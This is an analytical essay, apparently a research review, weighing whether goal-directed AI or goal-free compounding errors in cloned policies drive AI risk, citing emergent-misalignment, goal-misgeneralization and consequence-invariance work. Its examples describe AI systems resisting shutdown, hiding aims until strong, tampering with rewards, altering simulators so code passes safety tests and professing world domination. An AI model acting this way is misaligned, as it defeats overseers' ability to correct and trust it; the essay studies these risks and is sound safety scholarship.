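Similar patterns appear in other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) directly changed individual patterns in four models with publicly available weights. This made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these patterns and found stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers based on the same content did, so training a model on text about villains seems to matter less than training it to answer like one.

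Adopting a villain's manner may be only part of the explanation. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to keep different characters apart. Its evidence includes answers that models gave to questionnaires while playing various roles, and internal representations that varied in fewer ways after training on insecure code than after training on secure code. If this is right, some of the harmful behavior comes from a loss of ability rather than a new purpose.

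Some of these models do describe goals when asked. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), models fine-tuned on misaligned trivia answers wrote that they would seek world domination or personal power if nobody controlled them. But a model that has learned to write like a villain would give such answers whether or not it would act on them.

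Such statements don't always match behavior, either. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data, including insecure code, bad medical advice and risky financial advice. Some of the resulting models that gave harmful answers described themselves as misaligned, but others identified as aligned AI systems.

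Emergent misalignment therefore shows that copying can produce a broad disposition that the training examples never directly demonstrated. A test like the one Shah set for the tic-tac-toe programs could show whether that disposition includes a goal. For example, a researcher could give a model a task in which insecure code would protect users and secure code would harm them. A model with the goal of harming users would switch to secure code, while one that had only picked up a habit would keep writing insecure code.

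## Who says that pursuing objectives is the root cause, and of which dangers?

Researchers who trace AI danger to goals mostly worry that people will lose control of a capable system whose aims conflict with theirs. They don't claim that goals cause every accident. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues focused on loss of control because many AI researchers think it could end in human extinction, and they discussed deliberate misuse as a separate risk. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues applied "root cause" to misalignment rather than to AI safety problems in general. They describe misalignment as a system's outputs systematically steering decisions toward outcomes that developers and users did not intend.

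### From an ordinary goal to a dangerous plan

Stephen Omohundro, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell developed the best-known argument that goals are dangerous. The argument doesn't assume any malice. In the version that Bengio and colleagues gave in 2025, it runs roughly as follows:

1. A developer gives a system a goal that only approximates what people want. "Reduce the prevalence of deadly diseases" sounds harmless, but the prevalence also falls to zero if nothing is left alive.
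2. The system searches for ways to achieve the goal. A weak search finds ordinary solutions that people also like. A stronger search finds solutions that score well and that nobody wanted, like the factory in an old story that met its quota for the number of nails by making tiny, useless ones.
3. Plans contain subgoals, and some subgoals help with almost any goal. They include staying in operation, gaining resources and becoming more capable. Writers on the subject call these instrumental goals.
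4. People might switch the system off, so preventing them from doing so makes success more likely. While the system is weaker than people, hiding its aims works better than resisting openly.
5. A system that becomes strong enough can then secure its goal by taking control.

A calculation shows why the third and fourth steps don't depend on the goal. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of finishing its task if it keeps running, and a 20% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its chance of success is 72%. If it could disable the switch without hindering the task, that chance would rise to 90%, whether the task was curing a disease or sorting mail.

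The calculation shows that disabling the switch would be useful, but a system will disable it only if it chooses actions for their effects and looks far enough ahead to predict the effect of disabling it.

Bengio and colleagues also describe an extreme case called reward tampering. A trainer can teach a bear cub tricks by rewarding it with fish, but a grown bear can take the fish. Similarly, an AI trained on rewards might work out that its reward is a number in a computer's memory, and that controlling the memory would earn more reward than doing the task. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne showed in 2022 that, under certain assumptions, tampering is the best policy for maximizing long-term reward. This requires the trained system to pursue the reward itself, and as the bottle cap example showed, a system does not necessarily pursue what it was optimized for.

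### Danger from extraordinary competence

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) turned part of this argument into a theorem. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent reached them, and deontological if it scores the actions themselves. They class imitation as deontological because it compares the learner's action with the expert's, so their theorem does not apply to behavior cloning.

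In their model, the agent knows how its environment will respond to every policy. It chooses the policy that scores highest on a proxy, meaning an imperfect substitute for what the designer wants. They compare its performance with two baselines:

- An uninformed policy is chosen without any knowledge of the environment or the designer's wishes. A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained network would fall over and stay there.
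- An uninformed goal is one that has nothing to do with the designer's wishes. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random score would rearrange the world to suit it.

They call the agent's performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold v, which lies between these baselines. To stay above the threshold, the proxy has to contain a minimum amount of information about what the designer wants:

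information in bits ≥ (1/p) × [v log₂(v/w) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − w))].

Here w is roughly the value people can expect if a capable agent maximizes a random score. The probability p is a capable agent's average chance, across the possible environments, of achieving the outcome that is easiest to bring about. The bound is large when p is small, because the designer then has to say which outcomes are acceptable in a great many circumstances.

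Marklund and colleagues apply this to an AI that writes and runs a company's software. They estimate that describing a single safe outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need to describe millions or billions of them. But the result depends heavily on how rare safe outcomes are. If v = 0.5, w = 0.001 and p is one in a billion, the minimum is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte. The theorem also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the others. A second version lets the agent generalize perfectly within groups of similar outcomes, but not at all between groups.

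Under their conditions, simple or random behavior is safe, and it takes a capable AI to cause a catastrophe. For example, an AI that manages an energy grid might be scored on how few outages occur and on whether its code passes simulated safety tests. A very capable AI could loosen the sensor limits that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. An AI taking random actions would be unlikely to get even one change to the code accepted.

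Part of the contrast between competence and incompetence comes from the definition of catastrophe. The threshold for catastrophe is never higher than the performance of the best uninformed policy, so that policy can't be catastrophic. This is reasonable for a robot lying on the floor. But if a car is already traveling at highway speed, every uninformed policy may crash it, and the crash would not count as a catastrophe under this definition.

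The theorem also concerns an agent that actually maximizes its proxy. Developers often stop training early and freeze the network before people use it. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether a frozen network behaves as if it were maximizing anything. They prove that an agent with limited abilities can do better than the uninformed baseline even with a poor proxy, so an imperfect goal is not always harmful.

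### Three ingredients of dangerous agency

Bengio and colleagues (2025) divide agency into three properties, each a matter of degree. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Affordances are the actions a system can take, and so the changes it can make in the world. Goal-directedness is a tendency to prefer one outcome to another, all else being equal. They claim that a system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and that removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control.

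| System | Intelligence | Affordances | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person with locked-in syndrome | Human | Almost none | Yes |
| NVIDIA's car | Narrow | Steering | Disputed |
| The predictor that Bengio and colleagues propose | Broad | Stating probabilities | None intended |
| A general-purpose agent with internet access | Broad | Very wide | Yes |

On this account, goals are necessary for the danger but not sufficient. An engineer who can't tell whether a system has a goal could still make it safer by restricting what it can do.

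Their definition of goal-directedness depends on preference. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier has no preference if its training rewards only accurate probabilities, but it acquires one if the designer gives mistakes about one category double weight. By the same reasoning, they say that a language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed.

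Yet Bengio and colleagues also warn that a language model may pursue the goals of the people it imitates in the text it produces. If the model can also use tools or run as many copies working together, it may become more capable than the people it learned from. So they would not accept that a large language model lacks goals just because it was trained only to imitate.

They are less worried about cars, and cite Bojarski and colleagues' car as a narrow AI in a setting that involves agency. They suggest that such systems might operate safely if their limited abilities keep the risk of humans losing control of them small enough. "Safely" here refers only to that risk, so a car could be safe in this sense and still run off the road.

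The 2025 paper also warns that confident but wrong predictions could lead to catastrophe when people rely on them for high-stakes decisions. This hazard doesn't require the system to have a goal.

### Training that ignores consequences

Imitation could give a system goals that no one intended, and so could further training on human ratings. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues warned that such training rewards outputs for their effect on the raters, which favors a model that influences its audience. As a remedy, they proposed a predictor that only estimates how probable a statement is, given some context.

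The predictor learns from a fixed collection of records. Most take the form "this person said X on this date", and only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Training moves the predictor toward the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the records and a starting set of probabilities called the prior.

The training must also be consequence-invariant, which means that the effects of releasing a predictor's answers must not influence it, whether those effects are actual, predicted or desired. This rule covers the training objective, the method of updating the network, and the choice of which saved version to keep. Developers can still train the predictor on questions about consequences. For example, they could train it to estimate how a published warning would affect a bank, but they could not prefer a version because its warnings had kept banks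 open.

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical version. Take two futures that are equally likely given the past, and swap them everywhere, including in the predictor's answers. Write σ for this swap, J for the training objective and Q for the predictor. The objective is consequence-invariant if

J(Q) = J(σQ)

for every swap that leaves the past and the prior probabilities unchanged. If the objective rewarded Q for bringing about one of the two futures, it would give the swapped predictor a different score.

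They illustrate this with a number that moves up or down by one at each step, in a direction influenced by the predictor's published forecast. If the predictor itself passes the swap test, it can't push the number toward 5 from both sides, because its mirror image would push toward −5. But it could push the number toward zero, because zero is its own mirror image. A rule that steers a car back to the middle of its lane from either side has the same symmetry. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and say the amount of protection depends on how many such symmetries the predictor's questions can express.

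### A bound on dangerous predictors

Training never reaches the posterior exactly, so the designers also need to know how likely it is to produce a dangerous predictor along the way. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this probability:

1. Choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. A guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates to withhold any answer whose release would raise the risk of this event too much.
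2. Call a predictor dangerous if, even with the guardrail in place, releasing its answers would raise the risk by more than a set amount compared with releasing nothing.
3. Sort all possible predictors into bands according to their training loss.
4. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training begins, when the network's settings are random.
5. Let C be the most by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors within a band.
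6. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives the same limit for the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor.

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion. Consequence-invariance is meant to keep C small, because it removes any direct signal that would lead training toward the dangerous predictors. The theorem assumes C is finite but does not give its value.

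Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose the predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and harming 100 users would require 100 wrong safety judgments about each. If 1% of predictors make any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, then only one predictor in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ makes all 10,000.

They offer this only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume that mistakes are independent. A network's mistakes are unlikely to be independent, because a predictor that fails to recognize a harmful kind of flattery in one conversation will probably miss it in others. In the extreme case, where a single flaw causes all 10,000 mistakes, the share of dangerous predictors is 1%.

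No one can calculate R or C directly for a realistic predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

The theorem classifies a predictor by the effects of its answers, regardless of whether a hidden planner or an ordinary approximation error produced them, so it also doesn't test whether goals are the root cause. The link to goals comes from the informal argument that a dangerous pattern of mistakes is very unlikely to arise unless something selects for it.

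### The mistakes it leaves out

Bengio and colleagues leave out honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by too little data or computing power, as well as harms that could easily result from a single wrong prediction. One bad steering command can crash a car, so a car crash would usually fall outside the bound.

Another limitation is that they measure danger by the posterior's estimate of harm, which may differ from the harm that would actually occur. If the records contain no sign of a hazard, the posterior may give it a low probability, and a predictor that overlooks it will count as safe under the theorem. They treat whether the data reveal the relevant hazards as an important but separate question.

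The design offers some protection in unfamiliar situations. When the records support several explanations, the posterior spreads probability among them, and the guardrail can withhold an answer if a plausible explanation implies danger. This resembles the cautious imitator that asks for help when its models disagree. But the analysis assumes that withholding an answer is the safe choice, and Bengio and colleagues say that other settings need a separate analysis. Driving is one such setting, because a system can't safely stop giving commands in the middle of a bend.

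### Can the predictor learn from its own mistakes?

On-policy data, the usual remedy for drift, conflicts with this design less than it seems to. Bengio and colleagues forbid feedback from a predictor's released answers during the training run that produces the predictor, but a predictor needs such data less if nobody acts on its answers.

Suppose a driving policy and a predictor each make one mistake per thousand answers, and each gives 18,000 answers, as many as NVIDIA's car gives in ten minutes. If the predictor answers a fixed list of questions, it makes about 18 mistakes, and none of them changes the next question. The policy's first mistake changes the next camera image, which may make further mistakes more likely. A predictor with a goal would also avoid this drift if its answers didn't determine its later inputs, so in this comparison the protection comes from limited affordances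 rather than from the absence of a goal.

That protection disappears if someone uses the predictor's answers to choose actions. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues warned that a user could turn their system into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do, carrying out the answers and feeding back the results. The resulting agent could then drift just as a cloned policy does. Even without such a loop, a published forecast can change what it predicts, as when a price forecast moves the market. Their 2026 design therefore has the predictor account for the effect of releasing its answer, so that the forecast is still accurate once people have seen it.

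The 2026 paper also allows learning from deployment between training runs. Suppose the predictor predicts that a bridge is sound, and the bridge later cracks. The developers must not use the crack to adjust that predictor or to choose among its saved versions, but they may add a dated record of the crack to a larger collection and train a new predictor on that collection.

This resembles DAgger's cycle of use and retraining, except that DAgger adds an expert's answers to the training data, while this method adds records of what happened. It could correct errors in situations that earlier predictions helped create, but only after the next training run. DAgger's Mario experiment took 20 rounds, and retraining a very large predictor that many times would be expensive.

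The bound covers a single run on fixed data that nobody has selected to steer the result, and repeated runs also weaken these assumptions. If a predictor forecasts that a bank will fail, customers may withdraw their money and make it fail, and the next set of records will then contain the failure. Bengio and colleagues also forbid developers from letting deployment outcomes influence which predictors they choose later. A company would find this rule hard to follow, since it would naturally abandon a design whose forecasts had turned out badly. Their analysis does not cover training a predictor directly on its interactions with the world and their results, and they say such training would bring back the pressure they want to remove.

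### Are goals optional in capable AI?

A proposal to build AI without goals is useful only if such systems can be capable enough to compete. The researcher Eric Drexler argues in *The Resource Frame* (2026) that they can. He thinks people expect intelligent machines to have drives because every intelligent creature they know of is a product of evolution. Animals that failed to preserve themselves left fewer descendants, so evolution tied intelligence to survival. AI developers instead adjust a network's parameters to improve its performance on tasks. They can copy, pause or replace the network, and it need not have any tendency to preserve itself.

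Drexler accepts the argument about instrumental goals but stresses that it applies only if the system acts on a final goal rather than merely reasoning about one. He also accepts that AI systems can learn to behave in goal-directed ways by imitating people or through reinforcement learning, or can be designed to keep pursuing a goal. He considers these sources of goal-directed behavior easier to correct than drives that organize everything a creature does.

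He proposes dividing large projects among many systems instead of giving them to a single autonomous agent. Some systems would draft plans, others would criticize them, people would choose, and others would carry out limited tasks and report the results. Each system could be highly capable without a long-term goal of its own. Bengio and colleagues similarly put any agency that a task needs into separate code that people can inspect, and use the predictor to check the actions that code proposes.

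Drexler worries most that developers will select AI systems for pleasing people. He points to social media algorithms, which did what their designers asked and increased engagement but, in his view, also caused addiction and polarization. These algorithms still optimized a measure, so the example is better evidence against fears of a rebellious machine than against the danger of imperfect objectives.

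In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training a system to succeed at many difficult tasks also trains it to find ways around obstacles, and that a system that does this reliably behaves as if it wants to succeed. They expect the resulting goals to differ from the ones its developers intended.

Drexler says that his opponents have to show that every sufficiently capable AI becomes dangerous, while he only has to show that some designs do not. That is correct if the question is whether goals are necessary for capability. But the existence of a safe design is not enough to predict what companies will build. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues argued that competition between companies and between countries was already favoring more autonomous systems. Drexler's proposal also leaves the choice between plans to people, which a competitor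 in a hurry might regard as a delay.

The two sides agree more about how goals could arise than about how likely they are to arise. Yudkowsky and Soares emphasize training for success, and Drexler lists reinforcement learning as one possible source of goals. Plain behavior cloning doesn't reward success, so a cloned policy would have to acquire a goal from the people it copies.

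## Do compounding errors count against the root-cause claim?

Suppose a small network with no goal of its own steers a car from camera images and drifts off the road. This one case establishes the third step in the argument from compounding errors, that some hazards don't need a goal. The fourth step, that such cases weaken the root-cause claim, depends on how many of AI's dangers the claim attributes to goals.

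### Four readings of the claim

| The claim | Does a drifting clone refute it? |
|---|---|
| Objective pursuit causes all safety failures | Yes |
| Objective pursuit causes all failures under distribution shift | Yes |
| Objective pursuit causes all catastrophic failures | Only if the drift causes a catastrophe |
| Objective pursuit causes the failures that resist correction | No |

One counterexample refutes a claim about all safety failures, or about all failures under distribution shift. Few researchers would defend either claim, but refuting them matters in practice because anyone who believed them would expect a system without goals to be safe.

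A single counterexample would also refute the claim that goals cause all catastrophic failures, but a car in a ditch is not a catastrophe in the relevant sense. A defender could weaken the claim to say that goals cause most catastrophic risk, which no single case could refute because it is a claim about proportions.

A failure can be hard to correct because the system acts to stop people from correcting it, for example by hiding its errors or disabling its off switch. It can also be hard to correct because the usual engineering remedies don't work. A drifting car does nothing to stop its engineers from correcting it, and the usual remedies, such as DAgger and more varied recordings, mostly work.

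The argument is therefore strongest against claims that hardly anyone makes. People who worry about goals can also say that drift is a different kind of failure from the one they have in mind, and researchers have distinguished the two in several places.

### Wrong objectives and poor data

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, sorted accidents with machine learning by where the design process went wrong. They illustrated the possibilities with an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

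- The designer may choose the wrong objective. A robot that earns reward when it sees no mess might switch off its own vision. Perfect learning from unlimited data would not prevent this.
- The designer may know the right objective but be unable to check it often enough. The robot should throw away stray candy wrappers and keep stray phones, but it can't ask the owner about every object.
- The objective may be right while the data are poor or the model is too limited. A robot that has learned to clean factory floors with harsh chemicals might use them in an office, or try to wash the office pets with soap.

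*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* groups distribution shift with problems that arise when the objective is right but the training data or the model is inadequate. A cloned driver that drifts off the road fits this group too, because it would have stayed on the road if its data had covered the shoulder and its network had been able to learn from them. The paper is still influential. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) calls it the classic statement of the modern AI safety problem and also separates distribution shift from wrong objectives. So researchers have long recognized safety problems that don't come from a wrong objective.

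The boundary is less clear for behavior cloning than for the cleaning robot. Cloning scores the policy in states the expert visits rather than states the policy itself reaches, so an engineer could reasonably say the training objective was wrong. But the root-cause claim is about objectives the finished system pursues, and a badly chosen training objective can also produce a system that pursues no objective and steers poorly.

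Amodei and colleagues' other examples show that distribution shift can be serious. A speech recognizer trained on clean recordings may do badly on noisy ones while still being highly confident. An agent running a power grid might wrongly but confidently conclude that a region is short of electricity, and overload the grid by sending more. That agent might have exactly the goal its designers wanted. Correcting its goal would not prevent the overload, because the mistake is in its beliefs about the grid.

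### What happened in CoinRun?

Some failures under distribution shift do look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) gave the best-known example in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They used reinforcement learning to train an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

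They then placed the coin at random. The agent still avoided the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. It seemed to have learned to go right, which in training had always led to the coin. They made the wall at the end permeable to find out whether the agent was aiming for that instead. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran straight through it every time.

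A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), compared an agent of this kind with a program that switched at random among moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right. The trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels and the program in 55.50%. The agent's small advantage may have come only from being better at surviving.

Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization. The agent keeps its abilities in the new situation but appears to pursue a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. They contrast it with a capability failure, in which the agent no longer does anything sensible. To tell the two apart, they ask which of two kinds of model better explains the path τ that a policy takes:

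p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over possible fixed rules d

Here η is the probability of each goal or rule before anyone sees the path. A policy shows goal misgeneralization if it earns little reward and its paths are, on average, more probable under the agent model than under the device model.

Langosco and colleagues calculated these probabilities for policies in a small grid, where the aim was to reach a particular square.

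| What the policy does in the test | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Reaches the target wherever it is | 0.9999 |
| Goes to where the target was during training | 0.9999 |
| Knows one route by heart and moves at random elsewhere | 0.0674 |

A cloned policy that drifts off the expert's path resembles a policy that has memorized one route. It performs well on the path and badly away from it. By this test, its failure off the path is evidence that it is not pursuing a goal.

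Langosco and colleagues argue that incompetence risks only accidents, while a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed that partner skillfully and collected one penalty after another. Doing nothing or moving at random would usually have earned a score of 0 or 1, so the agent's competence made its score worse.

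Improving a system can also affect the two failures differently. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a system that plans with a model of how the world works. A better model would make the system less likely to blunder in new situations. But if the system had a biased idea of what to aim for, a better model would help it reach the wrong aim.

CoinRun also counts against an exaggerated version of the argument from compounding errors, which concludes that no danger of distribution shift requires a goal. A drifting car shows only that some of these dangers don't require one.

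### Mistakes and misalignment

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Google DeepMind plans to prevent AI from seriously harming humanity. It classes harm that developers did not intend as misalignment if the system knows its outputs will cause that harm, and as a mistake if it doesn't. For example, an AI that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it burns out a transmission line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance.

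They consider severe harm from mistakes alone relatively implausible. Safety engineering already prevents most human mistakes from becoming disasters, and they expect it to work for AI mistakes if people keep applying it. Defenses against deliberate attacks should also stop many accidents. They recommend four remedies:

- making the system more capable;
- keeping it away from situations with extreme stakes;
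- checking its actions with a separate safety system before it carries them out;
- introducing it in stages, as developers have done with self-driving cars.

Shah and colleagues name two exceptions. An AI doing scientific research might develop a dangerous technology without recognizing the danger, and military competition might push people to use AI where one error could be disastrous. Both exceptions count against the claim that goals cause *all* catastrophic failures, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that goals cause most of the risk. Shah and colleagues still expect mistakes to cause severe harm much less often than misuse or misalignment.

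Shah and colleagues define knowledge so broadly that drift may count as misalignment rather than a mistake. A system "knows" a reason for its output if that reason is present in the system or its training, even if the system could never state it. Under this definition, a program that rejects loan applications because of the applicant's ethnicity is misaligned, whether or not it has a goal.

Some drift might also count as misalignment. For example, a car can stay stopped because its network, which takes the previous action as an input, has learned to repeat its own braking. No designer would endorse previous braking as a reason to keep braking on a clear road. A car that hits something its camera can't see, however, has made a mistake. The division between mistakes and misalignment is useful for choosing remedies, but it doesn't separate failures with goals from failures without them, because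 neither car needs a goal to fail as it does.

### A theorem about learning from data

In *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2020) use a mathematical definition to distinguish two kinds of misalignment. They call misalignment strategic if the learner changes the world in order to score well during training, and agnostic if training doesn't change the world and the harm comes later, as a side effect of using the finished system.

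Their example of the strategic kind is a fleet of cars that keeps learning on public roads. The reward favors avoiding accidents, driving close to the legal speed limit and moving smoothly. One day all the cars stop. When the confused passengers get out, the cars lock their doors and drive away at exactly the legal speed. They score very well because the designers forgot to reward them for carrying people.

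Their example of the agnostic kind is a video service that learns to predict what viewers like. Binge-watching then spreads, although the training didn't aim for it. They compare this to the climate change that followed the invention of the combustion engine. They accept that agnostic harms can be catastrophic but don't regard them as a problem specific to AI.

They then prove that learning from data is not strategic. In their setting, each example is a pair (x, y), such as a camera image and the driver's steering command. The learner looks for a rule h that predicts y from x. A verifier is a function that looks at a sequence of states and decides whether it is acceptable to people. The proof runs as follows:

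1. Treat the data as a simulated world. At each step, the simulator picks one of the recorded pairs at random, and that pair is the state.
2. The learner sees x and responds with h(x). Its reward is higher the closer h(x) is to y, so maximizing the reward in this world is the same as ordinary learning from data.
3. The choice of h has no effect on which pair the simulator picks next. It affects only the response.
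4. The verifier sees the pairs but not the responses.
5. The verifier therefore reaches the same verdict for every possible h. If the recorded situations were acceptable to begin with, they remain acceptable whatever the learner does.

The proof is valid under its own definitions, and part of it applies to behavior cloning. While a network trains on fixed recordings, it can't improve its score by changing the situations it will face, because its outputs don't change the recordings.

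But the result guarantees very little about how the car will drive. A rule that steered into the trees at every bend would pass as easily as a perfect driver, because the verifier's input doesn't include the steering. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that leaving actions out of this input loses no generality. One could include each action by recording it as part of the next state, but the rule h would then affect the states, and the third step of the proof would fail.

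The same step fails once a clone starts to drive. In the simulated world, the mix of situations stays fixed, so if 1% of the recorded images show the car off course, every policy faces such images 1% of the time. On a road, the policy's own steering affects how often the car is off course. The simulated world is built on the assumption that examples are independent, an assumption Ross and colleagues had already rejected for imitation learning.

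Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would presumably classify the drift as agnostic, because their definition allows a non-strategic learner to cause harm outside the simulation. They attribute all such harm to malicious use or to "butterfly effects", the remote consequences of acting in a complicated world. Neither explanation fits a car that leaves the road a few seconds after a steering error, a problem its designers can foresee, measure and often fix.

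The theorem also doesn't show whether a finished network has a goal. It covers every rule h, including one that plans, because the verifier doesn't depend on what h does. Training on fixed data might still pass human motives on to a network. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that learning to predict human writing could explain some misaligned behavior in current models. The theorem doesn't cover an outer loop of selection like the one Krueger and colleagues added, which consequence-invariant training would exclude.

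Another theorem in *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* is more useful for catching drift. The policy acts in a simulator, where its actions affect what happens next, and a person inspects the results. If the person approves all n randomly chosen runs, and n is at least log(1/ν)/δ, then with confidence 1 − ν no more than a fraction δ of all runs are unacceptable. To be 99% confident that at most one run in a thousand is unacceptable, someone would have to inspect 4,606 runs and approve all of them. The guarantee applies to the real road only as far as the simulator resembles it, and it fails if people can't recognize a bad run.

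### What the two kinds of failure share

Despite these distinctions, a drifting car and an agent with the wrong goal have a good deal in common. Both are failures under distribution shift, and both can happen because the training data fit several rules that give different answers in new situations. Similar remedies can also work. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for the coin. Pomerleau's van and NVIDIA's car similarly learned from shifted images to return to the middle of the road.

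A system's own actions can cause the shift in both cases. Shah and colleagues showed this in 2022 with agents that collect apples while monsters chase them. The agents can also pick up shields, which destroy monsters on contact. One agent was trained on runs of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always around, and then ran for 200. After the early steps it had often destroyed all the monsters, so shields were no longer useful, but it kept collecting them and neglected the apples. An agent trained on runs of 100 steps did not have this problem. As with a drifting clone, the failure appeared only because the agent ran long enough to reach situations it had not trained on. But this agent reached them by doing its task well rather than by making errors, as a clone does.

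In another test, an agent earned reward by cutting down trees, which grew back more slowly when few were left. As it became better at cutting, it usually destroyed the whole forest, and it earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where trees couldn't grow back once all were gone, it cut them all down and could never recover.

Goal misgeneralization also may not always involve a goal. Shah and colleagues' definition requires only behavior that fits some goal, and they say the system need not represent one internally. In one of their examples, they showed the language model Gopher ten worked problems, each requiring questions about two unknown quantities. When they then gave it 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before answering. This looks more like a habit than a purpose. The CoinRun agent's tendency to go right could be a habit too. If so,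 the agent differs from a drifting car more clearly in its competence than in having a goal.

Incompetence can also do more damage when many cars share the same flaw. Suppose a company runs 10,000 cars, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of stopping in traffic on a given day. If the failures are independent, about 10 cars stop each day, and 50 would almost never stop on the same day. But if all the cars use the same policy and the cause is something they all meet, such as a new kind of road sign, all 10,000 may stop at once on one day in a thousand. The average is still 10 per day, but 10,000 cars stopped at once could block every ambulance in a city.

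Shah and colleagues describe how such failures might spread from one system to another. Training data usually come from a world in which many conditions stay constant, such as the absence of a major war or pandemic. If one of these conditions changes, a few AI systems may fail. Their failures change the world further, which may cause other systems to fail. This would be a kind of compounding error across society. Shah and colleagues raise it in connection with goal misgeneralization, but the mechanism does not require the systems to have goals.

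Some harms are also irreversible, whatever caused them. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, use a distinction they credit to Paul Christiano. A setting is low-stakes if a few bad decisions can't cause great harm before developers have time to retrain the system. If one decision can lose at most ρ, and developers retrain the system every k decisions, the stakes are low when ρk is small compared with everything that could be lost.

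If each decision can lose at most $100 and developers retrain the system after every 1,000 decisions, the most a company can lose between retrainings is $100,000, which a large company could absorb. Buhl and colleagues report that with a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 times as many steps, the average loss per step is about a tenth as large. But if a single decision can destroy the company, retraining afterward can't prevent the damage.

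ρ is much like u, the loss from a single mistake in DAgger's bound. Neither depends on whether the system meant to do harm. A cloned policy with no goal could cause a catastrophe if people gave it control of nuclear weapons. The claim that goals cause all catastrophic failures is therefore false in principle, even if compounding errors in a cloned policy have not yet caused a catastrophe.

The claim about failures that resist correction holds up better, but it doesn't fit every case. The agent in CoinRun did not resist correction, since a few randomly placed coins were enough to improve it. The claim fits best when a system understands that people want to change it and acts to prevent them. In Google DeepMind's 2025 report, Shah and colleagues called this their greatest concern. They had seen goal misgeneralization but had not yet seen it produce long-term goals, and they rated that possibility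 between very unlikely and plausible.

### How far can drift change anyone's mind?

Evidence favors one claim over another only if it is more likely under the first than under the second. In symbols,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | claim) / P(evidence | claim is false).

Suppose someone is 60% confident that most catastrophic risk comes from systems that pursue their own objectives, and then learns that cloned policies drift. If the claim is true, they would have put the probability of drift at, say, 98%, because the claim is no reason to doubt it. If the claim is false, they would have put it at, say, 99%. The odds of the claim being true fall from 1.5 to about 1.48, and their confidence falls from 60% to 59.8%.

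The exact numbers are invented, but the two probabilities should be close. Pomerleau foresaw the problem in 1989. Amodei and colleagues warned about distribution shift and wrong objectives in the same paper, and Bengio and colleagues explicitly left honest mistakes out of their safety argument. Anyone who knew about drift when they formed their opinion has already taken it into account and should not count it again. Further examples of drifting cars add little, because a person who expected the first will expect the rest.

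The same evidence is decisive against the claim that goals cause every failure under distribution shift. If that claim were true, a policy without a goal could never drift, so one genuine case reduces confidence in the claim to zero, however high it was before. Drift can also be strong evidence about a particular policy. In Langosco and colleagues' grid, the odds were about 14 to 1 that the policy that had learned only one route was not an agent. But knowing that this policy has no goal provides almost no evidence about where most catastrophic risk comes from.

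An observation would be stronger evidence if the two sides gave it different probabilities. One example is a major disaster that investigators trace to compounding errors in a system without goals. Someone might put the chance of such a disaster over the next decade at 5% if most catastrophic risk comes from goals, and at 20% if it doesn't. If they started out 60% confident that most of the risk comes from goals, the disaster would lower their confidence to 27%, and a decade without one would raise it to 64%.

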